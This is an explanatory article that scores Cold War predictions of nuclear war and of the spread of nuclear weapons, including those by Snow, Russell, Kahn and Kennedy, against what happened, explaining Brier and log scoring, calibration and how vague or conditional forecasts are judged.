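# Cold War predictions of nuclear war and nuclear proliferation, scored against what happened

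## What happened, and how a forecast is scored

The United States is the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war. It dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later, and Japan surrendered within the week. The Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, began soon afterwards and ended in 1991. During those years, scientists, writers, presidents and intelligence agencies made many forecasts about nuclear weapons. Some held that nuclear war was certain or nearly certain, often within ten or twenty years. Others expected rapid proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them, and spoke of fifteen, twenty or more nuclear-armed states before long.

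As of December 2026, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since then, but only as tests or engineering experiments. Nine states now have nuclear weapons.

On a first reading, the forecasters look wrong. How wrong they were depends on exactly what they forecast, how sure they were, and what counts as a state getting the bomb.

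### Which states got the bomb, and when

| State | Year | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | First test, three weeks before Hiroshima |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | First test |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | First test |
| France | 1960 | First test |
| China | 1964 | First test |
| Israel | about 1967 | First usable devices, by most accounts; Israel has never declared them |
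| India | 1974 | First test, which India called peaceful; open weapons tests followed in 1998 |
| South Africa | about 1979 | First device; South Africa built six and had dismantled them all by 1991 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | First tests; Pakistan could probably assemble a bomb by the late 1980s |
| North Korea | 2006 | First test |

Apart from South Africa, the states in the table are the nine that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists as nuclear-armed in its yearly announcement, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). SIPRI put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. By the table's dates, there were five nuclear-armed states at the end of 1964, seven at the end of 1975 and eight through most of the 1980s. The table leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine because Moscow kept control of the means to launch the Soviet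 warheads left there when the Soviet Union broke up. The last of those warheads went back to Russia in 1996.

Israel's date for acquiring the bomb is the least certain. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that Israel detonated a bomb in 1967, but nobody has confirmed an Israeli test in that year or any other. The usual reason for choosing 1967 is that Israel seems to have assembled its first devices around the time of that year's war with its Arab neighbours.

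The doubtful case in late 2026 is Iran. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, puts Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% purity, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons need. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has warned that this is enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decides to build them, but that it does not mean Iran has one, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites or been able to verify the stockpile since the first attack. They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency told its member states in November that it does not know exactly where the plant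 is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The right count of nuclear-armed states is therefore nine. It excludes Iran because there is no evidence that Iran has a weapon, but inspectors cannot currently check. Iran still belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Iran may leave it; Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports on an argument in Tehran about doing so. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test.

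### What makes a forecast scoreable

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to learn from old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check (the true figure was about 370). But a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be scored, because the forecasters never said how accurate a reliable forecast has to be.

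A forecast can be scored only if the forecaster names an event, sets a deadline, and either gives a probability or says flatly that the event will happen.

Tetlock and colleagues use what they call the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Their 1997 question about nuclear war passes. It asked a group of forecasters how likely it was that "one or more nuclear weapons will be used in combat", and specified that a warning shot would not count. For proliferation, in 1988 and again in 1997, they asked whether a given state would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the declaration with at least one verifiable test explosion.

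This second wording is fairly precise but still gives odd results. Under it, Israel has never become a nuclear-armed state, and India became one in 1998, not 1974. South Africa is the strangest case. When forecasters judged its chances in 1988, it already had several finished bombs, but it never tested one and revealed them only in 1993, after dismantling them. A forecaster who gave South Africa no chance of meeting the definition got a perfect score. Someone who predicted in 1975 that South Africa would have the bomb by 1985 would have looked wrong until 1993, though the prediction was right. Careful wording cannot remove this problem from proliferation forecasts, because states can keep their programmes secret.

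The deadline matters because without one a forecast of war can never be proved wrong, since the war could still come later, and because small risks add up. If an event has the same chance f every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such event in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. An annual risk of 1% therefore comes to about 10% over ten years and, in an example from Tetlock and colleagues, 63.4% over a hundred. Two people who agree about the annual risk can seem to disagree if one is talking about the decade and the other about the century.

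A forecast that names a date can still be scored in more than one way. Open Philanthropy describes a study it commissioned that treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast had put the share of Canadian women in registered employment in 1990 at 55.2%. The true share was 58.5%, so the forecast was close, but the study marked it wrong because the share had already passed 55% in 1985. A forecast such as "fifteen nuclear-armed states by 1975" has the same ambiguity. It can be scored on the number of nuclear-armed states in 1975 or on the year in which the number reaches fifteen, which it has not done.

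Confidence is also hard to score, because most long-range forecasters gave no probabilities and instead used words that can stand for very different odds. Open Philanthropy repeats a story about the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

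A vague forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading of it gives the same verdict, which helps a good deal with the Cold War record. For example, anyone who said flatly that there would be a nuclear war by 1970 was wrong, whatever they meant by "nuclear war".

### "Will", "will unless", "could" and "is able to"

Much of the argument about the Cold War record turns on sentences that sound alike and commit the speaker to very different things.

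"There will be a nuclear war within ten years" is a categorical forecast. It has no condition attached, so ten years without a nuclear war refute it. "There will be a nuclear war within ten years unless the great powers disarm" is a conditional forecast, and ten years without a nuclear war refute it only if the powers did not disarm. If they did, the forecast was not tested, and it is fairest not to score it. In practice, the condition tends to be only partly met. The powers did not disarm, but they signed treaties, limited some weapons and established a new practice of holding crisis talks by telephone and telegraph. The dispute is then over whether these steps were enough to count as the remedy, and forecasters seldom said in advance how much would be enough.

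"There could be a nuclear war within ten years" is an even weaker claim, because only proof that the war was impossible could refute it. Kennedy's well-known 1963 warning about fifteen to twenty-five nuclear-armed states was of this type, since he spoke of a possibility. Such a statement may be a sensible thing to tell the public, but it can't be scored until someone assigns it a probability, and that probability will be the scorer's guess at what the speaker meant.

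A statement that a state "is able to" build nuclear weapons describes what its laboratories and factories can do now or in the near future, not what its government will decide. For example, Grossi said Iran had enough material for ten bombs but did not say it had any. Lists of candidate states often mixed states that forecasters thought able to build nuclear weapons with those they thought likely to. Japan and West Germany could have built the bomb decades ago. An analyst who wrote in 1965 that both were able to do so was right, and it would be a mistake to count that as two failed predictions.

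Careful researchers can also blur this line. Open Philanthropy, quoting an earlier book by Tetlock, describes an exercise in which experts judged how likely 25 states were to acquire the "capacity to produce" nuclear or biological weapons. The later paper, apparently on the same exercise, describes the question as being about an official declaration and a test. A well-informed person in 1988 should have given Japan a probability near 100% on the first question and near zero on the second.

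### The Brier score and the log score

A forecast is scored from f, the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared difference between them, (f − x)². The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is −ln(f) if the event happened and −ln(1 − f) if it did not. A lower score is better on both.

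Suppose one forecaster in 1960 puts the chance of a nuclear war by 1970 at 90% and another puts it at 10%. No war occurred, so x is 0. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.9² = 0.81, and the log score is −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.30. The second forecaster's scores are 0.1² = 0.01 and −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.11. Other forecasts of the same event would have scored as follows.

| Probability given to a war that did not happen | Brier score | Log score |
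|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The two scores differ most at the bottom of the table. When a forecast fails, having said 99% instead of 90% makes the Brier score only slightly worse but doubles the log score. A forecaster who was completely certain and wrong gets an infinite log score, however good the rest of the record. C. P. Snow, the British novelist and former physicist, came close to this in 1960 when he called it a certainty that bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race went on. Few people who say "certain" mean exactly 100%, so Tetlock and colleagues treat every 100% as 99% and every zero as 1%. The Brier score is safer for categorical forecasts because it depends less on how the scorer reads them. Reading a failed "it will happen" as 99% instead of 95%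 raises the Brier score from 0.90 to 0.98 and the log score from 3.00 to 4.61.

Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. If someone thinks the chance of war is 30% but announces 90% to get attention, their expected Brier score, by their own estimate, is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81, or 0.57. Saying 30% would have given 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. Exaggerating worsens the expected score, though it may have been worthwhile for other reasons, perhaps because it got a treaty signed.

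### False alarms and calibration

A false alarm is a forecast that an event will happen, when in fact it does not. The term fits categorical forecasts best and 90% forecasts fairly well. It does not fit a 10% forecast, because someone who gave a one-in-ten chance of war by 1970 expected the peace that followed.

Whether 10% was the right number is a question of calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single event either happens or doesn't. Its observed frequency is therefore 0% or 100%, and no forecast in between can match it.

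Tetlock and colleagues split a forecaster's average Brier score into two parts, calibration and what they call refinement. To compute calibration, one groups the forecasts by stated probability, squares the gap between that probability and the share of events in the group that happened, and averages over all the forecasts. Refinement is low when the forecaster has separated the events that happened from those that did not. With only one forecast, refinement is always zero and calibration equals the whole Brier score. A 90% forecast of a war that never came scores 0.81. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% will also score 0.81 one time in ten, so the score from a single forecast can't show whether the forecaster is well calibrated.

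A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being skilled. Across the 1988 and 1997 rounds, forecasters faced 42 questions about whether a candidate would become a declared nuclear power within 25 years, and the answer was yes in five, or 12%. Someone who had known that rate in advance and given 12% to every candidate, including both Sweden and Pakistan, would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.105. Someone who had given 0% every time would have scored about 0.119, nearly as good, while missing every state that became a declared nuclear power. Because always predicting "no" scores well when an event is rare, a forecaster's Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score from that strategy.

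Proliferation forecasts are much more useful to score than war forecasts because they cover more outcomes. If fifty people predicted the same nuclear war by 1970, all fifty forecasts would be scored against a single outcome. A list of twenty candidate states gives twenty outcomes, since some of the states got nuclear weapons and most did not. Even these outcomes are not independent of each other. Pakistan, for example, held its first test 17 days after India's tests of May 1998, in response to them.

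## Predictions that nuclear war was certain or nearly so

Five forecasts of nuclear disaster recur in writing about the Cold War. They come from the novelist C. P. Snow, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau and the journalist Jonathan Schell. Many readers know them through John Mueller, an American political scientist who collects such statements to show that people have worried far too much about nuclear weapons. His book *Atomic Obsession* (2010) quotes Snow, Kahn, Morgenthau and Schell, and his magazine article *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018) adds Russell's forecast for the year 2000.

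Of the five, only Morgenthau predicted nuclear war outright, and he gave no date. The other four made their predictions conditional or named an alternative to war.

| Forecaster | What was to happen | Deadline | Condition or way out | Stated confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1950 | Human extinction, a collapse into barbarism, or a world government | End of 2000 | "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs" | One of the three "will" happen | Wrong |
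| Snow, 1960 | Some nuclear bombs go off, by accident or on purpose | End of 1970 | No agreement on nuclear tests, and a faster arms race | "certainty" | Wrong on the most natural reading |
| Kahn, 1960 | A "cataclysm" | 2000, "maybe" 1965 | Unless people think harder about strategy | "firm belief" | Cannot be scored |
| Morgenthau, 1979 | A strategic nuclear war | None | None | "ineluctably" | Not refuted, for want of a date |
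| Schell, 1982 | Human extinction or the abolition of nuclear weapons | "soon" | None | "trust and believe", said of abolition | Not a forecast of war; wrong about abolition |

### What Snow said

Snow gave his address, "The Moral Un-neutrality of Science", to a meeting of American scientists in New York in December 1960. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) printed long extracts in its newsletter the next month. Snow said the world faced an "either-or". The first option was to accept a restriction of nuclear armaments, which would begin "just as a token" with an agreement to stop nuclear tests. He admitted that this option was risky.

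He said the other course led to certain disaster. With no agreement on tests, the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union would continue and accelerate, and other countries would join in. Within six years at most, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs. He continued with the famous sentence, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of these bombs are going off."

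Either a war or an accidental explosion would have proved Snow right, though people usually retell his prediction as a prophecy of war. Earlier in the address, he argued that if enough states make enough nuclear weapons, some will blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness", and he added that the motives don't matter. Others at the time also took accidents seriously. In an essay reviewed in the same issue of the newsletter, Kahn ranked accidental triggering as a more likely cause of military action than deliberate calculation.

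Snow clearly did not mean test explosions, which were common. Two accidents before his deadline are a little harder to rule out. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and the conventional explosives in several of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. Some bombs had literally blown up, but neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, and Snow was talking about a disaster on a different scale.

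Snow's certainty was conditional, but Mueller does not always say so. In the body of *Atomic Obsession*, he reports that Snow's forecast applied if the arms race continued and accelerated. In the preface and in the 2018 article, he omits the condition, so Snow seems to have said flatly that several weapons would go off by 1970.

It is harder to judge whether the condition came true. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed an agreement on nuclear tests, but it still allowed them underground, and testing continued. The arms race also continued, and the world total rose from roughly 20,000 warheads in 1960 to nearly 40,000 in 1970. Only one more country, China, tested its first bomb between Snow's address and the end of 1966.

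Each way of reading the forecast gives its own score. The table counts "certainty" as 99%.

| Reading of Snow's forecast | Did the condition hold? | Result | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There will be a nuclear war by the end of 1970 | No condition | Wrong | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| There will be a nuclear explosion, in war or by accident, by the end of 1970 | No condition | Wrong | 0.98 | 4.61 |
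| There will be such an explosion if the arms race continues and accelerates | Broadly yes | Wrong | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| There will be such an explosion if the powers reach no agreement on tests | No, after August 1963 | Not tested | None | None |
| There will be such an explosion if several more states have bombs by the end of 1966 | No | Not tested | None | None |

The last reading is too generous. Snow presented the spread of the bomb to several more states as part of what was certain to follow, so its failure to happen is a mistake in his forecast and can't excuse it. The reading about tests is a better defence, since a test agreement was the first thing he asked for, but he called that agreement a token. He argued that the number of weapons and the number of states that owned them would make the bombs go off, so the reading about the arms race fits his reasoning best. On that reading he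 was wrong, because the number of weapons nearly doubled, the number of owners rose slightly, and no bomb went off.

Snow's reasoning also didn't support his ten-year deadline. He said he knew with "the certainty of statistical truth" that some weapons would explode. He had a reasonable argument that the danger would accumulate, since small annual risks eventually add up to near-certainty. But how long that takes depends on the annual risk, which he didn't estimate. For an explosion within ten years to be 99% likely, the annual risk has to be about 37%, and even a 95% chance requires about 26%. An annual risk of 2%, which most people would find alarming, gives a ten-year chance of only 18%.

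He had warned others against this kind of mistake only months before. At a Dartmouth College symposium, Snow (1960), in *Honorary Degree Assembly*, said that scientists must not exaggerate a danger even "for the best of reasons", because in the long run this does more harm than good. He said they should give an upper and a lower limit and admit that they are guessing in between, but in December he gave no limits himself. He was probably still sincere, since he also told the Dartmouth audience that the world was very near the brink of a cliff.

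Mueller is less charitable. He repeats the joke that a prophet of doom should choose a date five to ten years away, close enough to frighten people but far enough off that they will forget the prediction, and he remarks that Snow seems to have understood this. Still, the ten-year deadline is the best thing about the forecast because it lets anyone check whether it came true.

### Russell's three possibilities

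Russell's forecast covered a much longer period. Mueller dates it to 1951, but UnHerd (2021) traces it to the opening of a 1950 essay, *The Future of Mankind*. Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: the end of human life, and perhaps of all life on Earth; a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population; or a single world government with a monopoly of all the major weapons of war.

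None of Russell's three possibilities had come about by the end of 2000. If "will have been realized" means 95%, his prediction has a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of 3.00. These scores are for all three possibilities together. Russell did not say how likely he thought each one was, so we can't work out what chance he gave to nuclear war. He could have thought world government was the most likely of the three.

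The testable part of Russell's list is its conditional forecast. If one of the three outcomes must happen, then without a world government there will be a catastrophe by 2000. The powers adopted part of Snow's remedy but none of Russell's. The United Nations has never had anything close to a monopoly of major weapons, so by Russell's forecast the catastrophe should have come, but it did not.

Several leading physicists agreed with Russell. Mueller quotes Albert Einstein's statement that war is "inevitable" as long as there are sovereign nations with great power. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, held that without world government there would be no permanent peace and that atomic war would follow. Neither statement can be scored, because neither has a deadline. Russell's prediction had one, and its failure counts against the view they shared,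 at least for the first fifty years.

Russell's forecast should still count as wrong, despite the phrase "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". If that phrase covered everything he failed to foresee, the forecast could almost never be wrong. A fairer test is whether anyone at the time foresaw what happened, and Winston Churchill did. In a 1955 speech that Mueller quotes, Churchill said that safety might turn out to be the "sturdy child of terror", meaning that the great powers would keep the peace because each feared destruction. Historians still argue about whether fear of nuclear weapons was the real reason for the peace. But a well-informed person in the 1950s could plainly imagine a long peace between heavily armed rival states, and Russell's list left it out.

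### Kahn, Morgenthau and Schell

Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and became famous for writing calmly about how a nuclear war might go. In a 1960 book he wrote of his "firm belief" that the world would suffer a cataclysm before 2000, and perhaps even before 1965, "unless we have more serious and sober thought" about strategy.

Kahn said only "maybe" about 1965, and his forecast for 2000 depended on whether the serious thought took place. Mueller describes the later literature on nuclear strategy as massive, which suggests that the world did what Kahn asked and that his forecast was never tested. But Mueller also thinks that much of this literature had lost touch with reality, and someone who agrees with him could say that the sober thought never took place and that Kahn was wrong. Kahn did not say how much thought would be enough,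 so the question can't be settled.

Another forecast in Kahn's book is easier to judge. He thought it "most unlikely" that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for several decades. Mueller replies that the world did exactly that. If "most unlikely" means 10%, the Brier score is 0.81. But the score applies only if the arms race was uncontrolled. Mueller believes it was, because the arms treaties of the period achieved very little. If the treaties did matter, Kahn's forecast was not tested.

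Kahn did not regard nuclear war as certain. In his later book *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, he wrote that thermonuclear war might seem highly unlikely, "but it is not impossible". He was trying to persuade people to study the subject.

Morgenthau's forecast is the bleakest of the five. He said that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war" and that this would be a strategic nuclear war, meaning one in which the great powers attack each other's home territory. He did not believe that anything could be done to prevent it. Mueller writes that Morgenthau "proclaimed" this in 1979, which is misleading because he said it in private. The forecast is known only from Francis Boyle, a law professor who visited Morgenthau at his home in Manhattan on 10 November 1979 and asked him, at the end of a short conversation, what he thought about the future of international relations.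 Morgenthau was old and, as Boyle explains in *2011 Prospects for Humanity*, had a serious heart condition. He died the following July.

Morgenthau's forecast is categorical, but it has no deadline. Boyle also records that Morgenthau did not expect to live to see the war but was afraid that Boyle might, a remark too vague to set one. If the forecast covered the next twenty or thirty years, it failed completely, but Morgenthau could reply that the war is still to come. He was partly right that the international system was too unstable to last for long. The system he knew, in which two superpowers confronted each other, ended twelve years later when the Soviet Union broke up, without the war he expected.

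Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) became the central text of the American movement against nuclear weapons. Near the end he wrote that people would one day make a choice, and that it was hard to believe they would not make it soon. They would either "sink into the final coma" or, "as I trust and believe", wake up to the danger and rid the earth of nuclear weapons.

Schell said he believed the world would disarm, though Mueller quotes the passage in full and treats it as a prophecy of doom. The world has not disarmed, and Schell's mistake resembles Russell's. Both men thought the world had to choose between destruction and a complete political transformation, and overlooked the possibility that governments would keep the weapons for decades without using them.

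### People who expected no war

Michael Mandelbaum, an American scholar of foreign policy, forecast in 1983 that there would be no nuclear war. It was an unusual time to say so, since about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, that autumn. In a 1981 book that Mueller quotes with approval, Mandelbaum had already suggested that the tanks, artillery and bombers of the Second World War might have been frightening enough to keep the two superpowers at peace even without nuclear weapons.

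Confidence that deterrence would hold was fairly common in the 1950s too. Late in that decade, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that the balance between the superpowers was delicate, but he thought most commentators believed it was stable. As an example, he cited the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only an insane adventurer would attack.

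These forecasters were right and earn almost perfect scores, but that is weak evidence of skill. If the true chance of nuclear war between 1960 and 1991 was 20%, Rovere and Mandelbaum would probably have been right even if their reasons were poor.

### Mueller's charge of alarmism

Mueller's case does not depend on the five famous forecasts. Some of the less famous ones in *Atomic Obsession* are clearer failures.

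In 1945 the American diplomat Joseph Grew wrote that a future war with the Soviet Union was "as certain as anything in this world". He gave no date, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without such a war. If his forecast is read as a 99% probability, its Brier score is 0.98, although he didn't specify that the war would be nuclear. Before China had the bomb, a CIA director said that nuclear war would become "almost inevitable" once China got it. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and there has been no nuclear war in the more than sixty years since.

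The most useful of these statements gives a rate. John McPhee's 1974 book about the theft of nuclear material quotes a scientist who thought people should expect that once every four or five years a nuclear explosion "will take place and kill a lot of people." One explosion every five years would mean about ten between 1974 and 2026. If the explosions are independent of each other, the chance of seeing none is about one in 30,000. Even by the end of 1991, it was only about 3%. Unlike a failed prediction of a single war, this can't be explained by ordinary good luck, so the scientist's rate was much too high unless he meant it to apply only from some later date.

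Mueller thinks the errors arose because strategists concentrated on the worst case until it came to seem normal. He cites Bernard Brodie, himself a leading nuclear strategist, who complained in 1978 that his colleagues would introduce an idea with the words "It is conceivable that" and then treat it as worth spending money on. This habit could mislead the public. Wohlstetter, for example, had written that deterring general war over the following decade would be "hard at best". After the Cold War he said he had never thought such a war very likely, but readers of his earlier work had no way of knowing that.

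Mueller adds that fear of nuclear war rose and fell for reasons unconnected with the weapons. One index of American magazines lists more than 400 articles a year on nuclear subjects from 1961 to 1963, about 120 in 1967, an average of 71 a year from 1972 to 1978, and 665 in 1983. Yet the superpowers were adding missiles and warheads in the 1970s, when the public had largely stopped worrying. Mueller argues that warnings should have increased in those years if they had been a response to the weapons' destructive power.

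The absence of war doesn't prove that the risk was low, because the world may have been lucky, so Mueller relies mainly on evidence about what the Soviet leaders wanted. The historian Vojtech Mastny studied the records of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and found that all its war plans assumed that the West would attack first. He concluded that the Soviet Union had no wish to start a major war, so nuclear deterrence had nothing to prevent. George Kennan, the diplomat who had shaped American policy towards the Soviet Union in the 1940s, said much the same in 1987. Both superpowers also remembered the Second World War and did not want another. If this is right, the chance of a deliberate war was small throughout, and people who called war certain were wrong about the facts at the time. Mueller accepts that disasters were possible and that some caution was healthy, but he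 complains that caution turned into something close to hysteria, at great cost.

Parts of this serious argument are weaker than they look. The evidence about Soviet intentions is relevant to deliberate war but has little bearing on war caused by accident, folly or madness, which are the causes Snow named. It also has little bearing on the close calls in which leaders who did not want war might still have ended up in one.

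Mueller's argument about magazine articles also fits badly with the rest of his theory. He finds that public fear followed political tension between the superpowers more closely than it followed the size of their arsenals. But he also believes that political relations, not weapons, decide whether states go to war. By his own theory, then, people worried most when the danger was greatest, even if they exaggerated it.

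If the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War was 30%, avoiding one took only modest luck. Grew and the CIA director would still have been badly overconfident, and someone who warned of a 30% chance would have been right. Mueller leaves out this possibility when he writes that "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated."

### How such lists are made

A different objection is that Mueller chose his examples after he knew the outcome. Statements get onto a list like his because they are alarming, memorable and wrong. An analyst who wrote in 1960 that the chance of nuclear war in the next ten years was about 5% would not be on it. Suppose a thousand people wrote about nuclear war in a given decade and twenty of them called it certain. A list of those twenty would make their view look common, though it left out 98% of the writers.

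*Terror predictions* (Mueller 2012) is a compilation of warnings about terrorism selected for sounding alarming, so it can't show how often alarming forecasts are wrong. It begins with the physicist Theodore Taylor, who said in the 1970s that it was already too late to prevent the making of a few illicit nuclear bombs "here and there, now and then". It also includes an official's recollection that President Clinton, in the 1990s, had put the chance of a chemical or biological attack in the United States within ten years at 100%. A forecast of 100% was overconfident, but such an attack did happen in 2001, when somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died.

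Some of Mueller's evidence is not hand-picked. American polls taken before 1963 regularly found that a large share of the public expected another world war within 25 years. He also cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who wrote that in 1950 no American official could imagine that there would be no world war. Both suggest that pessimism was widespread in the early years. But the polls covered the general public, and a person could expect a world war within 25 years without thinking that nuclear war was certain or near. Gaddis's remark is also hard to reconcile with Wohlstetter's complaint, only a few years later, that most commentators were too relaxed.

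Later writers have tended to repeat the general impression without numbers. For instance, *A Dog That Didn't Bark* (U.S. Intellectual History Blog, 2020) states that many observers at the height of the Cold War thought a nuclear war probable and that some thought it virtually inevitable. Both statements are true, but they would be true whether these people were a tenth of all observers or nine-tenths. Measuring the share requires a survey that asked a whole group of people the same question before anyone knew the outcome, and that kept the replies of those who expected peace.

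## Forecasts of how many states would have the bomb

People who forecast proliferation usually gave numbers, dates or the names of states. John F. Kennedy gave the most quoted numbers, one set as a presidential candidate in 1960 and another as president in 1963.

### Kennedy's numbers

Kennedy (1960), in *Debate with Richard Nixon in New York and Los Angeles*, said there were indications, "because of new inventions", that ten, fifteen or twenty nations, including China, would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964. He did not name the inventions. He was calling for new arms talks with the Soviet Union, and he complained that fewer than a hundred people in the federal government were working on disarmament. Nixon defended the government's efforts but did not challenge the forecast.

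On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban treaty. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4 by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then said he saw "the possibility in the 1970's" of a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the weapons.

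| Year of forecast | Deadline | Nuclear-armed states forecast | True number at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| 1963 | 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| 1963 | The 1970s | 15, 20 or 25 | 8 at the end of the decade |

The actual counts include the undeclared weapons of Israel and South Africa. The gap between forecast and outcome looks wider if one counts only new nuclear states. In 1963 Kennedy feared that six more states would have the bomb by 1970, and eleven to sixteen more by 1975. The actual numbers were two and three. The world has never had ten nuclear-armed states at once.

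The 1960 forecast is the worse of the two, because Kennedy said "will" and attached no condition. He probably used "nuclear capacity" to mean having the bomb, since in the same answer he worried that other powers would "begin to possess a nuclear capacity" and spoke of controlling "these weapons". In that case he was right about China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964, but his total was at least double the actual number. A more generous reading is that he meant the ability to build a bomb, which ten or more states may well have had by 1964.

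Kennedy's 1963 forecast was about what "may" happen without success, by which he meant a test ban. Negotiators were then arguing about how many inspections a year a ban would need. The treaty they signed in August avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal, so the success he meant was only partly achieved. Whether this excuses the forecast depends on how much a test ban could have done. His Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, had told him that a partial ban was needed to hold down the number of nuclear-armed states but would not be enough by itself. Someone who believed this in 1963 should still have expected the number to rise after the treaty, though perhaps more slowly. If success also includes the NPT of 1968, nobody can say that the forecast was tested.

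Kennedy's Brier score depends on how the reader interprets "may". The score is a respectable 0.09 if the word means a 30% chance of ten nuclear powers by 1970, but 0.64 if it means an 80% chance.

Later writers have tended to make the forecast sound firmer than it was. In *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, Gard (2012) replaces Kennedy's words "unless we are successful" with an ellipsis, though he explains that the subject was a test ban. The Pakistani scholar Moeed Yusuf writes in a survey that Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 "new" nuclear states, which would have made a total of 19 to 29, since four states already had the bomb. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003), a selection of his remarks, opens with the 1960 forecast without noting that it failed, and leaves out the more careful one of March 1963.

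### McNamara's eight states

Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces Kennedy's 1963 warning to a secret memorandum that McNamara had sent him on 12 February. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. He thought many others could follow soon after, because the cost of the weapons "may come down by a factor of 2 to 5 times".

Adding eight new states to the four existing ones gives twelve by early 1973, between Kennedy's ten in 1970 and his fifteen in 1975. His figures of twenty and twenty-five seem to rest on the expected fall in cost. But the memorandum can't be where the numbers came from, since he had already used ten, fifteen and twenty in 1960. Those may go back to a study published that year by the National Planning Association (NPA), a private research group in Washington. The NPA's researchers concluded that twelve states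 could each make a few plutonium bombs within five years, and named fourteen more that lacked either the technical staff or the money. The link is a guess, but the numbers and the five-year horizon are consistent with it.

McNamara's memorandum also gave estimates of how soon each state could hold a first test and how much it wanted the bomb.

| State | Years to a first test | Motivation | What happened |
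|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | First devices about 1967 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built the bomb |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built the bomb |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Never built the bomb |
| Australia | Unclear | Low | Never built the bomb |
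| South Africa | No entry | No entry | First device about 1979 |

When the ten years ended in February 1973, two of the eight states had the bomb. India got it fifteen months later. Four of the eight have now built it, though South Africa has since given up its weapons. No state outside McNamara's eight got the bomb within the ten years. Pakistan and North Korea, which got it much later, are not in the memorandum's table as Lavoy reproduces it.

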